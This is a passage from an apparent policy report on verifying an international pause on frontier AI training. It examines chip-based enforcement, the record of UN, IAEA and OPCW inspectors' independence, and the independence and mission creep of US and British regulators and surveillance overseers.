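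Until the old chips are gone, inspectors would still have to check what those chips are used for, with the unfinished methods described above. Fithian accepts that the methods need more work, but argues that the scale of frontier training makes it hard to hide. In an article for Mint, he, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that anyone breaking the ban might need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that all of them were being used for something else.

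That argument is strong at the start of the pause but weakens if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose training Astra took five months on 100,000 chips. If efficiency then tripled every year, after ten years 16 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 16 days. If it doubled every year, they would need about two and a half years, and if it grew 1.5-fold every year, about 45 years. The three authors say that a pause could last a decade or more "depending on factors such as" this rate, so their claim is conditional on slow progress.

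Inference-only chips could also help with the research that makes training more efficient. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that developers can use inference to help train models as well as to serve customers. An existing model could, for example, write practice problems and solutions for training a new one, or search for better training algorithms. Developers would still need other chips to train the new model, but fewer if the search succeeded. Running a model for longer can also produce better answers without any training, so capabilities might keep growing during the pause.

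The choice of chip involves a further compromise. A flexible inference chip can run a corrected model if engineers discover a dangerous flaw, but someone may also find a way to train on it. A chip with one model built in carries much less of that risk, but any flaw in the model stays until somebody replaces the chip. Companies could add filters around the model, though these would not repair it.

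The Mint article would allow some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared and transparent work. This would protect valuable science, but inspectors would still have to read code and check results there, as under other plans. The article warns that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies unless governments regulated them. Those companies would have a strong interest in prolonging the pause and persuading the enforcer that nobody else's model was safe enough to approve.

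## Whether international inspectors can stay independent of states and their spies

Under most plans for an international ban, foreign inspectors would enter data centres that hold some of the world's most valuable secrets. A government is unlikely to let them in if it thinks they work for a rival's intelligence service. International agencies forbid their staff to take orders from governments, but governments can still influence the agencies by lending them staff, funding them, giving them intelligence or choosing their head. Governments have used all of these methods with the UN's inspectors in Iraq, the IAEA and the OPCW, though not necessarily all of them with each body.

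### UNSCOM and its borrowed staff

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. UNSCOM could inspect any site in Iraq without notice, a power Iraq accepted only because it had lost the war.

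UNSCOM had very few resources of its own. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, an official history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, governments lent UNSCOM nearly all its staff and paid their salaries. It began without a regular budget, so its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money. Until 1996 it was funded by donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and after that by 0.8 per cent of the income from Iraq's permitted oil sales. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

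Borrowing specialists from governments had advantages. UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months, and in the early years many governments sent their best people. A UN review led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim (*Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, 1999) found that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, dealt with more than 600 tonnes of chemical agents, and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995.

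Borrowing also let American intelligence use UNSCOM's equipment for spying. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi weapons sites to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that American technicians had built. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the technicians were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. Most of what the antennas picked up was ordinary military traffic, useful to American war planners but not to UNSCOM.

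Gellman's sources said Washington told neither of UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia. The CIA did tell their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. American officials had considered the danger that discovery would discredit international arms control, and decided that discovery was unlikely enough to take the risk.

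The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Gellman relied on documents and officials who spoke anonymously. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found any antennas. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat the government's earlier denials.

The United States had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the radio messages of Iraqi security units. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, and it helped them find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that the hidden antennas operated without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information unrelated to its job.

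Even the authorised operation produced intelligence that Washington could use for other purposes. Some of the Iraqis who hid weapons from UNSCOM also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so anyone listening to them would learn about that circle as well as the weapons. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials called this intelligence a by-product of the inspections. AI inspections could have similar by-products. If a military used the same data centre to train models and plan troop movements, records of chip activity might reveal something about both.

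The spying alone did not end the inspections. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years and had largely stopped cooperating before newspapers reported the spying. The inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq. A month later, the military analyst William Arkin argued that the targets, many of them linked to Saddam's security units, reflected what the United States had learned through the inspections.

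These reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, saw shaky political support as UNSCOM's main weakness. The two explanations are compatible, because governments that wanted to end the sanctions on Iraq could now cite real evidence of espionage. Iraq had been using complaints about spies as an excuse to hide weapons, but the complaints were at least partly true.

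### What UNMOVIC changed

The new inspectorate, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its staff on UN contracts, though it kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced people. It also trained a reserve of specialists from more than 50 countries. Its money still came from Iraqi oil sales. It bought most of its own equipment, including commercial satellite images, but still used surveillance planes that governments provided.

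UNMOVIC's most important new rule, recommended by Amorim's panel, was that information from spy agencies should flow only one way. Governments could send tips to UNMOVIC through a single office but would get no intelligence in return. UNMOVIC concedes that this may have discouraged some governments from helping, since an agency that supplies a tip wants to know whether it was right. But feedback can also reveal to the agency what the inspectors saw.

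The inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, and carried out 731 inspections in less than four months. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records Blix telling the Security Council that intelligence had been useful and had once led his team to hidden documents.

Blix also challenged American intelligence in public. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Council satellite photographs as evidence that Iraq had moved chemical weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Blix told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine. In March he said the inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile biological laboratories that American officials had described.

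Blix was not taking Iraq's side. He ordered it to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles because they exceeded the permitted range, and it had destroyed about 70 by the time the war began. He also did not say that Iraq had no forbidden weapons. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he recalled warning governments not to assume that weapons existed just because Iraq had failed to account for them.

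The inspectors left the day before the invasion. The CIA then ran its own search for the weapons under David Kay, a former nuclear inspector. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* describes him as having been one of the loudest advocates of invading. In January 2004 Kay told the Senate, "we were almost all wrong". His successor, former UNSCOM deputy chairman Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. These findings are unusually strong support for Blix's caution because they came from people who had good reason to want a different answer.

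UNMOVIC therefore kept its staff, money and information independent under heavy pressure from the United States, but it had no influence on the American decision to go to war. An AI inspectorate could likewise report honestly that it had found no secret Chinese project and still fail to convince an American president.

UNMOVIC also had nearly three years to prepare, mostly because Iraq refused to let it in. A ban on AI might have to start at once, and its inspectorate would be tempted to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. It would have few people to choose from in any case, because experience of training the largest AI models is concentrated in American and Chinese companies. According to UNMOVIC's history, very few countries have people who know how to produce biological weapons in bulk, which is a similar problem.

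The MIRI agreement requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, which is the opposite of what Amorim's panel advised. Neither government would need hidden listening equipment to get the inspectors' information.

### The IAEA's use of members' intelligence

Until 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared, so it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since made much more use of satellite pictures and intelligence from member states. In 1993 the United States showed the agency's Board pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency's 2011 report on Iran's past weapons research drew on information from more than ten countries.

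Governments with good spies can therefore influence where the inspectors look. Israel is an important source on Iran, although it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and almost certainly has nuclear weapons. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later named a warehouse at Turquzabad as another secret site. IAEA inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. A laboratory could test the samples, so the inspectors did not have to trust Israel. But Israel had chosen the target, and no foreign agency was passing on comparable tips about Israel's reactor at Dimona.

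The IAEA showed in Iraq that it could also reject a tip. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium in Africa. The following month, the United States gave the IAEA documents about a supposed deal with Niger. The agency's staff quickly found crude mistakes in them, including the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before. On 7 March, Director-General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. He also said his inspectors had found no evidence for American officials' claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

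The Bush administration later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that American intelligence had listened to his phone calls, looking for material to use against him. But the administration found too little support for replacing him, and the Board reappointed him in 2005.

His successor, Yukiya Amano of Japan, seemed closer to the United States. In a 2009 cable, which WikiLeaks published the next year, an American diplomat reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision. Iran's supporters often cite the cable, but it is the diplomat's account of private conversations, and a new chief may well flatter an important member. Amano's later conduct suggests he was more independent than the quote implies. He kept reporting that Iran was carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal while President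 Trump denounced the deal and prepared to leave it.

An AI agency could check some tips from intelligence services as the IAEA did at Turquzabad, for example by visiting an undeclared data centre and counting the chips. But if an intelligence service reported that a declared site had trained a forbidden model months earlier, the agency might have to either take the service's word or make no finding.

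### Iran's claim that inspectors helped Israel

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the Director-General, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack with a biased report.

Iranian state media also made a more serious accusation in June, that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom assassins later killed. They cited secret documents that Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained from Israel. No independent investigation has publicly confirmed that the documents are genuine or that any inspector leaked a name.

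Israel could also have identified the scientists through the stolen archive or its own agents in Iran, and some names were public. A 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, whom Israel killed in June 2025. An inspector could still have leaked other names, but the deaths alone are weak evidence that one did.

Grossi rejected the accusations, saying that it was absurd to blame the war on his report and that the report contained little that was new. During the bombing he also said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which did little to help Israel justify its attack.

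His denials did not restore access. Iran let inspectors visit some undamaged sites later in 2025, but not the ones that Israel and the United States had bombed. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, in September, but not the other main facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Also in September, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

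The agency still cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it says could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. Libnanews rightly adds that the lack of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium to a weapon.

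On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors could not return to the damaged nuclear sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the agency's real reason for asking was to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

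This suspicion would make sense even if every inspector were honest. The IAEA reports to a Board that includes the United States, so an accurate account of the damage would help Washington decide whether to bomb again. Independence does not solve this problem, because the danger comes from accurate reporting.

An AI agency would have the same difficulty, because a complete register of the world's large data centres would also be a list of targets, and both MIRI drafts would allow members to attack dangerous projects. The agency could keep precise locations secret, as ISIA would for declared training runs, but an attacker could often find a large data centre by satellite. Secrecy would be more useful for details not visible by satellite, such as which building holds the most important chips.

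### The dismissal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000 the member states unanimously gave him a second term, due to run until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him to resign, accusing him of poor financial management, a lack of openness and damaging staff morale. He disputed all three accusations.

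In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to pass a motion of no confidence in the director-general, José Bustani. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the countries taking part had voted to remove him, but abstentions did not count against the motion.

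Bustani believed the United States wanted him out because of Iraq. He had been trying to persuade Saddam Hussein's government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and might have weakened the case for war. American officials said they objected only to his management. Bustani also alleged that Washington had threatened to withhold its contribution, about a fifth of the agency's budget, if he stayed.

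He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232* set aside the dismissal in July 2003. The judges found that the conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and had given extremely vague reasons. They did not rule on his theory about Iraq or on the alleged threat over money.

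The Administrative Tribunal reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if member states could dismiss the head of an agency whenever they liked. It said a dismissal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay and €50,000 for the injury he suffered.

The ruling was in Bustani's favor, but it came 15 months too late to protect his work. By then the OPCW had a new Director-General, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. The case is therefore a clear failure of independence in appointments.

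The agency's ordinary safeguards could not have protected Bustani. The OPCW (2018) staff regulations require employees to promptly tell the Director-General about improper pressure from a government, but Bustani was the Director-General, and the governments pressing him were also his employers. Both MIRI drafts would let the governing council recall the proposed agency's head early, so a similar dismissal might not break the rules. Three years after Bustani's dismissal, ElBaradei survived American opposition mainly because other governments would not join it.

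### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government for using chemical weapons and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, but its mandate at that stage did not allow it to say who.

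Leaked documents then revealed disagreement inside the agency. Ian Henderson, an engineer and experienced inspector, had concluded that the two gas cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped to draft an early report, complained that managers had altered it misleadingly and left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine. One dissenting inspector also claimed that a senior manager had brought in American officials to tell the team that Syria was responsible.

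Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, gave a very different account in 2020. He said the two men had seen only part of the evidence. Henderson had not belonged to the official investigating team. Whelan had never gone to Douma and had left the agency before it did most of the analysis. Arias said they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

A separate OPCW team re-examined the case and concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had probably dropped the cylinders. It considered and rejected the theory that rebels had staged the attack. The agency did not name the outside experts it had consulted, so critics could not question them. Russia, which was fighting on Syria's side, rejected the conclusion.

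After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that his security services had pressed them to deny that a chemical attack had taken place. This undermines some of the testimony used to argue that the attack was staged. On balance, the evidence supports the OPCW's main finding. The leaks prove that its experts disagreed, but not that the United States changed the result.

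The agency still handled the disagreement badly. It could have published the technical objections with a detailed reply, so that outside specialists could judge them. Instead, both sides treated the argument as a test of loyalty. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak for the dissenters at the Security Council, and the United States and its allies voted to stop him. An AI inspectorate would probably face similar disagreements, because experts could interpret the same computer records differently. If it hid these disagreements, a later leak could make even a sound finding look political.

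### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases are famous because something went wrong. The IAEA makes around 3,000 field visits a year, and the OPCW has inspected chemical plants thousands of times since 1997. Very few of these visits have led to accusations of spying, which is a good reason to think inspectors can usually do routine work without becoming an arm of an intelligence service.

But nobody can reliably estimate from the known cases how often states misuse inspections, because successful spying leaves little trace. The public learned about UNSCOM's antennas because officials talked to a journalist, and other operations may have stayed secret. According to UNMOVIC's history, many of its lessons may also not apply elsewhere, because Iraq had to accept much harsher inspections than most countries ever would.

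The most important difference is that a ban on advanced AI would require inspectors to examine the United States itself, as well as China. In Iraq, Iran and Syria, inspectors examined countries much weaker than the United States, and critics often feared American influence on the inspections. The IAEA inspects some civilian nuclear sites in both the United States and China, but under voluntary agreements that let each government exclude anything it considers important to national security. No international agency has yet had to tell Washington or Beijing that it was running a forbidden weapons programme and demand that it stop, and Bustani lost his job over a much smaller dispute.

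Monitoring equipment could also cause more suspicion than it did in Iraq. UNSCOM's relay stations stood in the open, where Iraqi technicians could take them apart. A circuit hidden in a chip or a sealed monitoring device is far harder to find. China and the United States would have equal reason to distrust each other's devices in their data centres.

The United States and Russia worked on a similar problem with the IAEA between 1996 and 2002. They wanted instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held more than an agreed amount of plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon it came from. Engineers built prototypes, but the two governments never used them for actual inspections. Both sides needed to trust the instrument as well as the result, and the same would be true of an AI monitoring device.

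Spies who wanted the code held by an AI inspectorate might not need to recruit anyone inside it. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with hacking equipment in the boot of a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. The Russians were trying to break into the agency's wireless network while it was dealing with the attack in Douma and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain.

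## Whether national watchdogs stay independent and within their powers

International inspectors have to stay independent of many governments at once, whereas a national AI regulator would depend mainly on one government and, for much of its expertise, on a few companies. Either the government or the companies could sway its decisions. The regulator's access to data centres could also lead to mission creep, which means using a power for purposes beyond the one the legislature intended. The United States has a long record of undue influence on its nuclear regulators and of mission creep under its surveillance laws.

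### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and keeping it safe. The same five commissioners therefore decided how fast the industry should grow and which safety measures it had to pay for. In the mid-1960s, experts working for the commission calculated that an accident at one of the larger reactors then planned could kill 45,000 people. The commission kept this work secret until 1973, when it released the papers under threat of a lawsuit.

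Further damage came in 1972, at hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's fuel if a pipe breaks. Internal memos showed that some of the commission's own safety specialists doubted the systems would work as claimed. Two years later Congress gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved weapons and reactor development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Safety was one reason for the split, but after the oil embargo of 1973 the government also wanted one agency to develop every source of energy.

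The NRC could be tough. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had miscalculated whether the pipes would survive an earthquake. But the accident at Three Mile Island happened two weeks later, and a presidential inquiry found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's old promotional attitude survived at the NRC, which had inherited the commission's staff.

Companies can influence a regulator even when it has no duty to promote them. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that what an early shutdown would cost the owner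 had strongly influenced the decision.

Relying on a company's own experts can be worse. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain to officials a new system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress could keep an AI regulator out of the departments that promote AI, but the regulator would also need enough of its own engineers to check companies' claims.

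### Presidential control since 2025

On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which covers agencies that Congress designed to be partly independent of the president. These agencies must send important draft rules to the White House for review, and their staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The White House budget office can also adjust their spending. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety decisions.

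In May a second order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order brought back part of the conflict Congress had tried to remove in 1974, though faster licensing may well be sensible, because the NRC had often taken years over each design.

On 13 June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC. Trump had first appointed him in 2020, and his current term ran until 2029. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause.

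The Supreme Court ruled on the legality of such dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 it held 6–3 that Trump had acted lawfully when he removed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), their dismissal letters alleged no misconduct and said only that keeping them would be "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

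Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power, in the Court's view, includes issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in federal court. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections against dismissal, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably dismiss their members at will too. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

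The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. A new AI commission would have no historical tradition to cite.

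### What remains of protection for AI commissioners

An AI commission created by Congress to enforce a ban would have to make rules, judge violations and sue companies. A law that let the president dismiss the commission's members only for misconduct would therefore almost certainly be invalid. Without that protection, a commission loses much of the advantage it once had over the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, although a president would still have to replace several people instead of one.

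Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, so that at least one member from the minority party must agree. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

A quorum rule could backfire, because a president could end enforcement of an AI ban just by dismissing enough commissioners. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, only two members remained, and for most of the year the board had too few to decide cases. A supermajority rule might also fail, depending on its wording, if the president left the minority party's seats empty. After the dismissals of March 2025, the FTC had only Republican members, and its chairman now also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

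Roberts also wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office already audits federal spending for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president cannot cut short. Congress could probably create a similar body to study compliance with an AI ban and publish its findings. That would make it harder for a president to quietly ignore a violation, but only officials answerable to the president could order a shutdown or prosecute the company.

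### How American surveillance outgrew its purpose

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States over twenty years. The NSA and its predecessors had been obtaining copies of international telegrams since 1945. The FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's phones and tried to destroy his reputation. Many of these operations began as searches for foreign spies or violent extremists and spread to civil rights campaigners, anti-war protesters and politicians' opponents.

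The Internal Revenue Service, the civilian agency that collects US federal taxes, is a closer parallel to an AI regulator. The Church Committee found that it had created intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973 and had started tax investigations for political reasons. The agency misused its wide access to private records without having a spy agency's legal powers.

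Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires the government to get an order from a special court before it conducts most national-security surveillance inside the United States. The court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised secret programmes that bypassed the court. One of them intercepted Americans' communications with suspected terrorists abroad, and the government sought the court's approval for it only after journalists exposed it in 2005. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2026), by a privacy lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, calls this programme a clear violation of the act.

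Another programme collected records of a large share of American phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. From 2006 the government ran it with the court's approval under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. Officials argued that everyone's records were relevant because some of them might prove useful.

NSA analysts were allowed to search the phone records only for numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. A judge wrote that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The court temporarily restricted the searches but let the collection continue without the public's knowledge.

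That changed in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Snowden. The following January the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress banned bulk collection the next month, and the NSA stopped in November.

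The expanded power to demand business records expired in 2020, but agencies can still use it in investigations that began earlier. Senator Wyden's office claims that agencies more than quadrupled their collection of these records in a year. The claim is consistent with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which counts 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers in business-records collection in 2025, up from 63,260 in 2024. One large investigation could account for much of the rise, and one person can have several identifiers.

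### Searches for Americans under Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance act in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Americans write to foreigners, so those messages enter the database too. The agencies may not target an American under Section 702, but they can search the database for an American's name or email address.

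The FBI used 119,383 distinct terms in such searches in 2022, according to the official summary *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. ODNI reports 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. Ten searches for the same email address count once. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together approved or used another 7,724 terms in 2025.

The surveillance court had found serious abuses before the numbers fell. In 2011 it ruled that part of the collection was unconstitutional because it included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Opinions released in 2023 described FBI searches for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. From 2018 the law required FBI agents to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal cases. Goitein told the Senate that the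 FBI never complied in the six years the rule was in force.

Ordinary courts have been even slower. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, on terrorism charges in 2011. A federal judge ruled only in December 2024 that agents should have had a warrant to search Section 702 data for his messages, and the judge still let prosecutors use the evidence.

Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. FBI agents must now record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer beforehand. With a few exceptions, they may no longer search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime. The Justice Department must audit every search within 180 days. Goitein accepts that the court's opinions and an inspector general's report suggest fewer violations since then.

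But the counts may overstate the fall, because FBI agents also ran searches that nobody recorded or audited. They used a tool that filtered messages already on their screens, so they could pick out an American's communications without entering an official search. The Brennan Center, citing newspaper reports, says that the Justice Department shut down this tool but the FBI kept using a similar one, and that the NSA and CIA had their own.

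The surveillance court reportedly objected to these tools on 17 March 2026, in the same ruling that let the programme continue for another year. The public found out only because the New York Times reported it on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel has told Congress that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches are compliant, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. That figure does not cover searches the bureau did not record.

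Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a longtime critic of the programme, said in the Congressional Record (2026) that governments used to work with the court to fix such problems, but that the press was now reporting an appeal. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, which Wyden (2026) said it refused to do. The 2024 law sets a 180-day deadline for reviewing whether important opinions should stay secret. If that deadline applies to this opinion, it passed in mid-September, and the opinion was still secret in October.

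Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235–191 to extend it to 2029, but the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey court orders issued before the expiry. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, but he wants Congress to renew the law before companies start refusing to comply.

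The power will therefore have lasted nine months longer than the law. If Congress gave an AI enforcer temporary powers, it would need to specify whether existing orders would end when those powers expired. Otherwise, just before the deadline, officials could obtain an order to monitor a company for a year.

### The watchdog that lost its members

In January 2025 the White House dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the watchdog that had criticised the phone-records programme. That left one Republican, too few for the board to formally start new investigations. Two of the dismissed members sued. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

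The board kept operating, and ODNI reports that in September 2025 it published a review of privacy rules for intelligence agencies. The review found that the agencies had successfully updated their policies. That finding may be correct, but only one board member was left to oversee the review, and there was no member from the other party who could publish a dissent.

Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit government departments from inside, one night in January 2025. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In September 2025, a judge ruled that he had broken that law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

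These watchdogs could not order anyone to stop. Their influence came from access to secret files and freedom to report what they found, and a president could end both by removing them. An AI regulator's internal auditor would be just as easy to remove. If the auditor found that officials were passing companies' code to the military, the president could dismiss the auditor before the report came out.

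### Britain's judicial commissioners

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive surveillance, such as intercepting someone's calls or hacking a phone, needs a warrant from a minister. The warrant takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, approves it. In an emergency the surveillance can start before the commissioner approves it, but it has to stop if approval does not come within three working days.

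The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Only a vote of both houses of Parliament can remove them, except in cases such as a prison sentence or bankruptcy. This is stronger protection than American commissioners now have. It is incomplete because the commissioners' budget comes through the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants they review.

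The commissioners also inspect the police and intelligence agencies and publish figures on errors, as an earlier watchdog did. That watchdog reported 1,199 errors for 2015, when public authorities obtained about 760,000 items of communications data, such as phone records and internet account details. Some errors led police to the homes of innocent people. The agencies report many of the errors themselves, so a rise can mean more mistakes or more honest reporting. American reports on Section 702 give more prominence to the number of searches than to the number of mistakes, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the rules work.

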